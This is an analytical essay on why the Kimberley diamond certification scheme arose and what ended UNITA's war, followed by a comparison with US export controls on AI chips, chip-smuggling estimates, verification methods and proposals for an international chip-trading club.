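Campaigners, industry and African governments were all acting on conflict diamonds before the Fowler Report came out. Global Witness published *A Rough Trade* fifteen months before the report, De Beers stopped buying Angolan diamonds five months before it, and African mining ministers asked South Africa to organise a response one month before it. The usual account of the Kimberley Process puts the report earlier in the sequence. In that account, UN sanctions failed, the report shamed the people who had broken them, and then campaigners took up the cause and governments and industry agreed to certify diamonds. People who give this account often also credit the scheme with ending UNITA's war, but it began ten months after Savimbi died.

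Why the scheme was created is therefore a separate question from why the war ended. The scheme has five plausible causes: the legal ban, the Fowler Report, the campaigns, the interests of De Beers and Antwerp, and producing countries' fear of losing their market. One way to compare them is to ask what would probably have been missing without each.

### The ban and its certificate

The 1998 ban did not keep UNITA's diamonds off the market, but it gave the negotiators a model. Smillie, who took part in the talks as a campaigner, writes that the first Kimberley meeting followed the example of the Angolan certificate. The delegates could extend that certificate, and without the ban they might have spent much longer on chemical identification and the other methods they considered. Without it, Fowler would also have had no mandate to question De Beers about diamonds.

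The ban did less to pressure the industry. Most of the purchases that embarrassed De Beers came before the ban, and the campaigners' most shocking pictures came from Sierra Leone, whose diamonds the UN did not ban until July 2000.

### What the Fowler Report added

Fowler pressured De Beers long before the Panel reported. Möllander (2009), who chaired the investigation, recounts in *UN Angola Sanctions* that Fowler warned the company's chief executive in London about a consumer campaign that Global Witness and Amnesty International were preparing. Fowler also said he would publicly hold De Beers responsible if the Panel found it trading in conflict diamonds. Fowler told Möllander he believed these talks had led the company to withdraw from some markets in southern Africa.

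Both men have an interest in the Committee's reputation, and De Beers gave a different reason, that the Angolan certificates were unreliable. Even on Fowler's account, the threat came partly from the campaign and partly from the prospect of a damaging UN report, so the Panel may have influenced De Beers before it had written anything.

Möllander also writes that the Kimberley Process was already under way when the Panel reported. This is not quite right, since the first meeting took place two months later, but South Africa had begun to plan. Even though he chaired the Panel, Möllander does not claim that its report led to the process.

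Without the report, governments and companies would probably still have met in 2000. But they would not have had the Security Council's endorsement, and the industry could have kept treating the campaigners' claims as allegations. The campaigners had also influenced the report. *The Quest for Regulating the Global Diamond Trade* (Bieri, 2009) points out that the UN's investigators had to uncover at least as much as a small London group had found a year earlier.

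Exposure worked on De Beers and Belgium, which had large legal businesses to protect, but it had much less effect on people who lived by smuggling. The Panel named Victor Bout, the businessman behind the airline Air Cess, and according to Möllander he kept delivering arms to conflict areas for another eight years. The UN Security Council's Monitoring Mechanism concluded in December 2000 that neither "naming and shaming" nor certificates of origin would stop dealers from buying UNITA's diamonds. UNITA had long-standing customers whom nobody had yet named, and its good stones gave these customers an advantage over their competitors.

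### Campaigners, companies and producing countries

Bieri, a sociologist who conducted more than 20 interviews with officials, campaigners and people in the industry, thinks the campaign was decisive. Pretorius agrees that campaigners forced governments and companies to negotiate, because the campaigners had the power to launch a boycott.

The two differ over what happened next. Bieri credits the campaigners with making the outcome faster and more rigorous, while Pretorius describes governments as taking over. The text adopted at Interlaken supports Pretorius, since it left out the regular inspections the campaigners wanted. But they kept pressing, and in October 2003 the participants agreed to a system of voluntary reviews, which supports Bieri.

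The best evidence that the campaign mattered is how little happened before it. In 1996, neither De Beers nor the producing countries proposed a worldwide certificate, although UNITA was selling far more diamonds than it would in 2000. By the time they changed their minds, UNITA's trade was shrinking, but the public knew more about it.

But a campaign was not enough on its own. Bieri notes that later campaigns against "blood oil" and coltan, a mineral used in mobile phones, achieved much less. She suggests that this is partly because people regard oil and phones as essential and diamonds as a luxury. Coltan also has a more complicated supply chain than diamonds. So the diamond campaigners probably owed much of their success to their choice of product.

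Commercial interest is a weak explanation if it means only that controls suited De Beers. De Beers and Antwerp's diamond traders had had the same interests for years without asking for certificates. The campaign gave them more to lose by doing nothing.

The structure of the trade helps explain why the industry came round so quickly. Smillie writes that once De Beers was willing to engage, the problem of uniting thousands of small family businesses "barely arose". Bieri likewise sees the company's dominance as an opportunity for the campaigners, because it gave them one main target. If the trade had consisted of a hundred medium-sized firms, the campaigners would have had to win them over one by one, and holdouts could have taken customers from those that agreed. De Beers also had less to lose by agreeing, because by 2000 it had given up all its sources of alluvial diamonds, the kind that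 governments found hardest to control.

The producing countries started talks between governments because they were afraid of losing their market. If they hadn't, Britain might have taken the lead, as it tried to do in October 2000, or the US Congress might have passed its own law. Either could have led to some kind of control. But African exporters would have had less say, and they were the ones who objected to letting trading countries rely on warranties, so a scheme designed in London or Washington might have allowed it.

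The campaigns therefore look like the most important of the five causes, since they gave both De Beers and the producers their reason to act. The concentration of the trade and the producers' fear come next, because without them the pressure might have produced only promises from a few companies. The ban mattered mainly for the scheme's design. The Fowler Report seems the least necessary to the scheme's creation, and did more to help enforce the sanctions on UNITA.

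### Did the industry learn or calculate?

Scholars also disagree about why the companies cooperated. One common explanation is that companies join such schemes to protect their profits and increase their influence. Another is that they come to accept new standards of conduct by dealing with people who hold them, which political scientists call socialization. Kantz argues in *The Power of Socialization* that each explanation is incomplete. In Kantz's view, the diamond industry influenced others and was influenced by them, but its "structural and discursive power" was crucial to this process.

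Structural power comes from a company's position in the economy, and discursive power from its ability to shape how people talk about a problem. De Beers' hold on the supply of rough diamonds gave it structural power. The industry used discursive power when it presented controls as a way to protect honest producers from a few criminals.

Some evidence suggests that attitudes changed. Alex Yearsley of Global Witness told Espelund in 2002 that De Beers was moving from "a colonial mindset" towards slightly more enlightened business practices. Bieri describes officials, campaigners and executives who had got to know one another at meetings and receptions. In October 2004, after Partnership Africa Canada had presented a report on the poverty of diamond diggers, De Beers proposed a joint conference on the subject. By then the scheme was running and the threat of a boycott had faded, so the proposal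 is harder to explain as a response to pressure, although it was also good publicity.

But socialization cannot explain the first decisions. De Beers left Angola, and the dealers' and manufacturers' associations endorsed certificates, before most of the meetings where people might have learned from one another. Socialization better explains why the companies stayed in the talks when governments were slowing the negotiations.

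Changing attitudes outside the industry may also have helped. By the late 1990s, people were more likely to hold companies responsible for distant harm and to expect other countries to act in civil wars. This could explain why Human Rights Watch got little response when it complained about De Beers' Angolan purchases in 1994, but not why the campaigns over oil and coltan did less well a few years later, when these attitudes were at least as common.

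Explanations that focus on campaigners and companies also do not easily explain the scheme's limits. The governments in the talks had reason to want a definition that covered rebels and excluded violent governments, while campaigners and companies had little reason to want one.

### What ended UNITA's war?

UNITA lost most of its diamond income before the ban could have had much effect. The figures below for 1996, 1997 and 1999 come from the UN Security Council's Monitoring Mechanism, and the 1998 figure comes from Global Witness. They are rough, and some measure UNITA's diamond production while others measure its earnings.

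| Year | Estimated value of UNITA's diamonds | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | $800 million | UNITA's mines reach their highest output, and it starts a major rearmament. |
| 1997 | $600 million | UNITA's main mining partners leave the Cuango valley in October. |
| 1998 | $200 million | The diamond ban takes effect in July. |
| 1999 | More than $150 million | UNITA loses Andulo and the mines near the Kwanza river. |

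The big fall came between 1997 and 1998, mainly because UNITA had given up its best-known mines during the peace process. It opened new ones near the Kwanza river but struggled to find investors. The threat of sanctions may have deterred them, but so may the low value of the stones, which were worth about $105 a carat, compared with up to $300 in UNITA's best areas.

The Mechanism thought an earlier diamond ban would have helped prevent or shorten the war. This seems right, because in 1996 UNITA had a great deal of income to lose and had not yet rebuilt its army, whereas by July 1998 it had bought many of its weapons and had a stockpile of diamonds to sell.

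The war turned against UNITA in the autumn of 1999. Government troops had failed to take Andulo and Bailundo in December 1998, but they attacked again in September 1999 and captured both towns. According to the Mechanism, UNITA lost most of its capacity for conventional warfare in this offensive, along with its communications centre, important mines and the safe base where buyers came for its diamonds. By the end of the year it had also lost its old headquarters at Jamba, and it went back to guerrilla warfare.

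Sanctions may have contributed to that defeat. UNITA's army needed a steady supply of fuel and spare parts for its vehicles and heavy guns, and during 1999 it ran short of fuel and cash while its suppliers raised their prices. The Mechanism thought sanctions had made deliveries more dangerous for carriers and much more expensive for UNITA. It also reported that publicity had made UNITA's old allies hesitant, and that UNITA had to set up new sales channels in South Africa because investigators had exposed the old ones. The freeze on UNITA's money seems to have had less effect, since the accounts governments found held no large sums.

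However, the government had the same nine months to prepare its second attack, and oil money to pay for it. The Mechanism had no doubt that sanctions and military operations were together hurting UNITA, but found it hard to judge how much.

The effect of sanctions is even harder to judge after Andulo fell. UNITA was importing far less, and its people often carried supplies over the border on foot. Military defeat would have reduced its imports even if nobody had enforced the sanctions, because UNITA had lost the airstrips where planes used to land and had turned to guerrilla warfare, which requires less fuel and fewer heavy weapons than conventional warfare.

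Möllander writes that UNITA was greatly weakened by 2002, "partly" because of closer monitoring. Andrew Bone of De Beers told Espelund that the industry's actions had also contributed. Neither man was neutral, but their claims were fairly modest and are consistent with what the Mechanism found at the time.

Sanctions did not make UNITA give up. It fought on for 28 months after losing Andulo. Government troops killed Savimbi on 22 February 2002, and the war ended six weeks later, according to SADOCC's *UNITA sanctions lifted* (2002). A shortage of money would probably not have ended the war so suddenly. Sanctions most likely weakened UNITA and somewhat hastened its defeat, but the army's offensive and Savimbi's death decided the outcome.

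### The embargo ended before the scheme began

The Security Council then removed the sanctions in stages. On 17 May 2002 it suspended the travel ban on UNITA's leaders for 90 days. In October it voted that the measures it had already suspended would end on 14 November, as AFP's *UN Security Council Votes End of Sanction Against Former Angola Rebels* reported. Resolution 1448 ended all the remaining sanctions, including the diamond ban.

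Uppsala University's *Angola* gives 9 December 2002 as the date of the resolution ending the embargo, while SADOCC puts the vote on 10 December. Uppsala's date is probably right, because it comes from a list of the resolutions themselves. On either date, the embargo that began the process ended about three weeks before the certification scheme started on 1 January 2003.

So the scheme cannot have helped to defeat UNITA, although the talks may have made some dealers more careful. Yearsley acknowledged to Espelund in 2002 that the campaigners had "missed the boat" in Angola and Sierra Leone, and said the scheme was meant to prevent similar wars in future.

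This also weakens one of Bieri's main claims, that the campaign and the scheme cut conflict diamonds from around 15 per cent of the trade to less than 1 per cent. By her own account, the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone both ended in 2002, so most of the fall would have happened without any certificates.

A rebellion that continued after 2003 is a better test. Bieri describes one in Côte d'Ivoire, where rebels held part of the diamond-rich north. The UN had banned the country's diamonds and the certification scheme was in force, but smugglers were still getting some of the stones onto the world market in 2009.

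## How do today's controls on AI chips compare with the diamond embargo?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers get round the restrictions much as UNITA's buyers got round the diamond ban, by moving goods through third countries under false papers. But the chip controls are one country's law and are meant to keep a product from certain buyers, whereas the UN Security Council's resolution 1173 was meant to cut off UNITA's income.

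### What American law forbids

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. BIS said in 2022 that their purpose was to deny China chips that could help with "military modernization, including nuclear weapons development", intelligence work and surveillance (quoted in Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). In October 2023 it extended the rules to chips sold in other countries to companies headquartered in China.

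In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports to most of the world and limited how many chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration withdrew it a few months later and did not replace it for a year and a half, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

In January 2026 BIS made it easier to sell some AI chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that licences would be refused with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, a powerful but no longer leading chip, and for equivalent or weaker chips. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) reports that the seller must certify that there is enough supply for American customers, and that an independent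 laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The US government also takes a 25 per cent fee. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out that sending the same chips to China from a third country still faces a presumption of refusal.

By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

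BIS tightened the rules again on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres in South-East Asia, which let them use restricted chips without importing them. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs licensed chips if it supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is roughly the output of 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The new rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for American-owned users. It formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

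The restriction on renting chips may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that its regulations did not cover computing sold as a service. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over such services, which suggests it doubted that it already had that authority.

Congress has been considering a further measure, the Chip Security Act, since May 2025. It would make the Commerce Department require location verification for exported AI chips, and would require manufacturers to report credible signs of diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources quoted by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia,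 chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, so the Act was not yet law. Eastland describes the requirement as location tracking "or inventory monitoring", so companies may be able to comply without tracking every chip.

### How many chips reach China anyway?

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate of AI chip smuggling to China. It puts the total at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power but only 3 per cent of the world's.

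Epoch AI reached this figure by taking a weighted blend of two estimates. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing or been diverted, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, and got a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers selling smuggled chips in China by the number of chips each was likely to sell, and got 700,000.

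The result depends heavily on what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI assumes about a quarter, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. Two cases also make up almost 90 per cent of the reported total. One is the Super Micro case, which is before the American courts. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips may have gone to China, but their absence does not prove it.

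Combining the two estimates also made the range too narrow. Its lower end, 290,000, is higher than that of either estimate, which would be reasonable if the two were independent, but they share some cases. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that roughly 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, which is close to Epoch AI's figure for that year. But Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the agreement is weak confirmation. Several hundred thousand chips have probably been smuggled, but nobody can say whether the true figure is nearer 300,000 or a million.

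Trade statistics provide separate evidence of possible smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smillie found a similar gap between Belgium's diamond imports from Liberia and Liberia's exports. The diamond importers were probably lying about where the stones came from, but the Chinese server figures may be more accurate than Malaysia's, because China does not forbid the sale of these chips and importers have less to hide. The gap is consistent with smuggling, but it doesn't show how much took place, because not every server contains restricted chips.

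### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* does not name the servers' manufacturer, but the press has widely identified it as Super Micro, a Californian company. One of the accused, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded Super Micro. Prosecutors have not charged the company itself.

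Prosecutors allege that the men used a company in South-East Asia as the apparent buyer, and that it bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department says that at least $510 million of servers went to China illegally in a few weeks of April and May 2025, and that "massive quantities" went in total. News reports often give $2.5 billion as the value of the smuggled goods, but the department gives no figure for the total. The men allegedly gave Super Micro's compliance staff false records and put out thousands of dummy servers for inspectors to count.

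Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His co-defendant Ting-Wei Sun, a broker, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Sun's plea makes the broad allegations much more credible, but it does not establish what the other two defendants knew or did.

Sellers' own checks sometimes work. Gerut describes another alleged scheme, in which three people tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million through false buyers in Thailand. The deal collapsed because of one company's compliance controls.

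### What a check on a chip can show

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten checks that governments or companies could introduce within about a year. Some establish where a chip is, and others establish who has bought it or what the user is doing with it.

Location checks go furthest beyond what a diamond certificate can do. A certificate cannot follow a diamond once dealers have mixed it with others. An advanced AI chip has a serial number and a unique cryptographic key, so an inspector can check years later whether that particular chip is still where it should be.

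One method of locating a chip uses its response time. A trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply that only it could have produced. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 600 kilometres and cannot be in China. A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because ordinary network traffic also causes delays, but it would give inspectors a reason to visit.

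Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. They warn that a capable smuggler might interfere with the timing. The method also works only once a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it would miss diversion during shipping.

Inspectors could also choose chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy. If an owner had secretly sent a fifth of its chips to China, ten random requests would miss all of those chips only about 11 per cent of the time. This check wouldn't work with diamonds, because the owner could substitute another stone of the right size and colour.

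Checks on the buyer are less reliable, because ownership records can be false or out of date, and a buyer that looks legitimate on the day of the sale can resell the chips the next month. Exporters would find out who owns and runs a customer, compare the names with official blacklists, and look for hidden links to restricted companies. A diamond certificate names the exporter and importer but does not show who owns them or who supplied the stones. Officials in Luanda lacked that information, and it was what they needed most.

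Checks on how buyers use the goods have no equivalent in the diamond trade. The harm from AI chips comes from what the buyer does with them, whereas the Security Council was concerned with what UNITA bought with its diamond money, not with what jewellers did with the stones. An exporter of chips can compare a customer's stated purpose with its known business, but Avellar and Grunewald rate this check's effectiveness as low because a front company can defeat it. Auditors could also calculate how much computing a cloud company had supplied to each customer, based on the number and speed of the chips and how heavily and how long the customer used them. But some of the most dangerous uses, such as weapons development, may not need much computing power.

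These ratings are the two researchers' judgements, not the results of tests. For example, they rate on-site inspections as highly effective, but the alleged dummy servers show how inspectors could be fooled if they only count boxes and read labels. To be certain, inspectors would have to switch the equipment on and check the chips' identities electronically. They would also need to know which chips should be there, and BIS has no central register of who owns them.

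### The two regimes point by point

| | Diamond embargo, 1998 | AI chip controls, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal source | A Security Council order that bound every UN member | US law, which also applies to American chips abroad |
| Target | One seller, UNITA | Buyers from China and certain other countries |
| Transit states | Had to refuse uncertified Angolan stones, but did not have to certify their own exports | Five need licences for their imports, with an exemption for American-owned users |
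| Paperwork | A certificate from Angola's government | A US licence where the rules require one, and statements about the final user |
| Makers' attitude | De Beers first defended its record, then backed certificates for every diamond | Nvidia first denied any diversion, then began to require location checks from some customers |
| Who investigates | National authorities and, from 1999, the UN's Panel of Experts | US agencies, with help from journalists and researchers |

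The UN ban had wider legal reach, but the United States has more power to enforce its controls. Every UN member was supposed to keep out UNITA's diamonds, but the Security Council had to rely on governments to enforce the ban. American investigators can arrest people, and the most serious charge in the Super Micro case carries up to 20 years in prison. Their power is weakest in China, where the chips end up and which regards the American controls as illegitimate. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy told Gerut that the United States was "abusing export control measures".

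The United States can also relax its chip controls on its own, whereas the Security Council would have needed another vote to relax the diamond ban. In early 2026 the Commerce Department approved 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, which probably amount to more computing power than all the chips smuggled up to the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's median estimate.

The chip trade also runs in the opposite direction. Diamonds went from thousands of diggers to De Beers and Antwerp, while chips go from a few designers to server builders, distributors and many resellers. An American official can know exactly what Nvidia has made and who bought it first. Chips become harder to track after the first sale, when they pass to companies the official may never have heard of.

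The US risks repeating one of the UN's mistakes with transit states. When the Security Council banned Liberia's diamonds, dealers wrote other countries' names on their forms. Requiring licences for chip exports to Malaysia and Singapore may push smugglers towards countries where no licence is needed. BIS has partly prepared for this. It can add countries to the list, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), and it has threatened import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion. The governments that helped UNITA never faced such penalties.

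A chip buyer's false statement resembles the end-user certificates that UNITA's arms brokers used more than it resembles a diamond certificate. In both cases, somebody in a third country claims to be the final buyer, and the seller has to decide whether to believe it. Togo's arms purchases from Bulgaria did not fit Togo's needs, and BIS tells exporters to look for the same kind of mismatch. It also forbids them from deliberately avoiding information about whether an order is suspicious.

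Nvidia's position has changed much as De Beers' did. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. That July, American industry groups told Congress that the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements were burdensome and might not work. But in November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can report where its chips are. By then Huang was about to testify in Congress after a scandal over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, according to Lau and colleagues. As with De Beers, public embarrassment seems to have changed the company's position after years of legal restrictions had failed to.

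However, Nvidia has less to gain from controls than De Beers did, because De Beers wanted loose stones off the market. Nvidia loses customers when controls work, and it gets paid for a chip whether or not a later owner smuggles it. It also worries that foreign buyers will not trust chips that report their location. The company may therefore do little more than Congress demands.

### Is there a Panel of Experts for chips?

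No international body appears to publish findings about named governments and AI chips in the way the Panel did for UNITA's diamonds. A UN panel on chips is very unlikely, because the UN did not impose the controls and China could veto the panel.

American prosecutors do part of the Panel's job, and in one respect they do it better, because defendants can answer the charges in court. A hearing of that kind might have prevented the Panel's mistake about Ronnie De Decker. But prosecutors charge people and companies, not governments. The Justice Department's announcement of the Super Micro charges does not name the South-East Asian country where the apparent buyer was based, so readers cannot tell from it whether officials there knew.

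Much of the public evidence about places and companies comes from outside the courts. Newspapers reported the Megaspeed allegations, and Epoch AI compared the trade figures. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips. None of these investigators can claim to speak for more than one country. Foreign governments can dismiss the committee's findings in particular as part of America's rivalry with China.

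The Megaspeed case also shows why an outside investigator might be useful to the Americans themselves. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the department handed the case to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, almost a year after handing over the case and less than a month after the newspaper reported on Huang's relationship with the former executive.

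Chip investigators may soon have better witnesses. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A salesman or shipping clerk could be as useful in a chip case as UNITA's defectors were to the Panel. But a witness who would get a share of the fine has a reason to exaggerate, so investigators would need independent confirmation, which the Panel did not always get.

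## What does the diamond history suggest for a trading club in AI chips?

The American chip controls shut out particular buyers, much as the 1998 ban shut out one seller. A closed trading club would go further, because its members would sell advanced chips only to countries that had accepted common rules. Researchers have proposed several versions of this, usually drawing on other regimes. For example, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) draws on the treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons. No published work appears to apply the history of the Kimberley Process to AI chips, so any lessons from it are untested inferences.

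### Three proposals for shutting out outsiders

The idea goes back at least to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which used civil aviation as one of its models. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines, and the United States can ban the airlines of a state that falls short. The paper proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries in a similar way. Members would refuse AI products from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them chips.

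They also suggest making this refusal a condition of certification. Governments usually have to find the political will to punish each offender, and many prefer to leave that to others. Under this rule, a government that kept trading with outsiders would risk losing its own certificate. The diamond scheme similarly requires its participants to bar trade with non-participants.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not comply with safeguards set by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agreement would apply the same rule only to large quantities of the most advanced AI chips, and a new agency would write the safeguards. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that these chips made up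 less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips.

The most drastic plan is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but sales to non-members would face a presumption of denial.

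| Proposal | Who certifies | What outsiders lose | How a state gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | A new International AI Organization | Markets for their AI products, and possibly imports of chips | It writes the common standards into law and shows that it can enforce them |
| Belfield | A new International AI Agency, which sets safeguards and helps to check compliance | Large quantities of the most advanced AI chips | It commits to the safeguards, tracks its chips and passes the check |
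| Scher and colleagues | A technical body that authorises and tracks chip sales, under a council of the United States and China | AI chips and the machines that make them | It joins the treaty and accepts monitoring of its chips |

Scher and colleagues ask the most of members. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member would have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared sites open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover clusters far smaller than the big data centres. Outsiders who tried to build superintelligence could face sanctions and, in the last resort, action to disrupt their work, whereas the worst penalty under the diamond scheme was lost trade.

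The proposal by Trager and colleagues would cost states the least to join, because its organisation could monitor companies for states that lacked the staff. The low cost matters because, as the diamond arithmetic showed, the countries with the least trade to lose have the least reason to pay for controls. Trager and colleagues also consider a club of like-minded countries, which could start sooner and share information more freely, but they expect other states to see it as less legitimate.

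### Do chip-supplying states already have a club?

Belfield describes the American controls as relying on the cooperation of Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which make chips or the equipment to produce them. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export* (2025) finds that American allies often have no equivalent of the US trade blacklist, or of the rule that extends US controls to some foreign-made goods. But they can generally introduce some controls on advanced chips.

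Older groups of supplier states, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, coordinate exports of sensitive goods. Trager and colleagues describe a "no undercut" policy in such groups, which stops a buyer refused by one member from going to another. This would be useful for chips. But these groups coordinate refusals, often on geopolitical grounds, and do not promise a country chips in return for regulating AI.

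Pax Silica, a newer American-led group, began in December 2025 with a declaration of shared aims for the AI supply chain. This cooperation could help prepare for a club, but the declaration doesn't bar members from trading with outsiders. The supplier states are roughly where the diamond trade would have been if Antwerp, London and Tel Aviv had agreed which parcels to refuse but had not told other countries how to qualify.

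### Could the American controls grow into a club?

The Angolan ban gave the Kimberley negotiators a certificate that they could extend to every country. The American controls could give a chip club more, including a legal definition of the chips that matter, a licensing system and investigators who know how smugglers work. Belfield would start from these controls and add a register of advanced chips. He thinks the register could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Audits would follow, then security features on the chips. Members would not cut off countries outside the club until the last stage.

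The Kimberley Process did not need UNITA as a member, but a chip club without China, the main target of the American controls, would leave out a very large country. China is unlikely to accept a system it sees as an American weapon just because more countries have adopted it.

Belfield answers that the existing controls cut China off completely, whereas his agreement would give it a way to regain access. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2024. Since January 2026 the United States has been willing to consider selling China some advanced chips in return for a 25 per cent fee, so China may see less reason to accept foreign supervision of its AI companies to get them.

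The UN diamond ban also contributed less to the later scheme's legal basis than to its certificate. Governments still had to pass new laws, and eleven asked the World Trade Organization for a waiver. Trager and colleagues think the restrictions they propose would probably comply with trade law, which has exceptions for safety and national security. A government might still have to show that the danger was serious, that its restrictions helped, and that no milder measure was reasonably available. That would be easier if any country that met the standards could join. Switzerland defended the diamond scheme at Ottawa on the same grounds.

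### Would naming governments work?

Belgium tightened its diamond controls and Bulgaria promised to change its arms export law, although the Security Council punished neither. Public lists seem to have influenced governments in finance too. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, publishes "grey" and "black" lists of countries with weak controls. Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but add that it is hard to tell whether this reduced money laundering.

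Malaysia and Singapore may respond to exposure as Belgium did, because they have a legal trade in computing equipment that a scandal could damage. But Belgium also accepted that the UN ban was legitimate and faced pressure from campaigners at the same time. Evidence that Chinese companies have evaded American law is unlikely to embarrass a government that rejects the law. Countries that trade with both China and the United States may also distrust evidence that comes only from Washington.

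A treaty that included China would reduce this problem. Scher and colleagues want continuous monitoring at declared sites, including by inspectors, so visits would not depend on an accusation. The diamond campaigners asked for routine inspections but did not get them at Interlaken.

Undeclared sites would be harder to inspect. Under the draft treaty, the council must approve any "challenge inspection" of a suspected violation, and it generally can't do so unless both the United States and China agree. If that rule covered sites in those two countries, either could block an inspection on its own territory, much as a diamond-trading government can refuse a review visit.

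### Would the chip industry support the rules?

The chip industry is even more concentrated than the diamond trade was. Scher and colleagues write that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Belfield writes that many steps in AI chip production have between one and three manufacturers, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59.

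The concentrated diamond market made it easier for De Beers to get the rest of the trade to cooperate, but the company did so only once it feared that shoppers would stop buying diamonds. Smuggling by others gives Nvidia's customers no similar reason to stop buying chips, and the company's recent move towards location checks came when it was in trouble with Congress, not with its customers.

Governments could therefore impose rules on the chip industry fairly easily, but they should not expect the industry to ask for them. Nvidia might come to support a club if it has to follow strict rules itself, because it would want its foreign competitors to follow them too. De Beers made a similar calculation after it left Angola and other dealers bought the diamonds it had given up. But a club of American allies would not bind Nvidia's Chinese competitors, because they would still be outside it.

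### What lawful trade would members protect?

Botswana and Namibia wanted diamond controls because they had a large legal trade to protect. The chip proposals depend on the same incentive, since countries would accept supervision to keep buying chips. Belfield thinks this incentive would be strong because nobody can usefully stockpile advanced chips for long. Each generation is out of date within a few years, sometimes within months, so a company that cannot buy the next one soon falls behind. UNITA, by contrast, could keep selling its diamond stockpile after it lost its mines.

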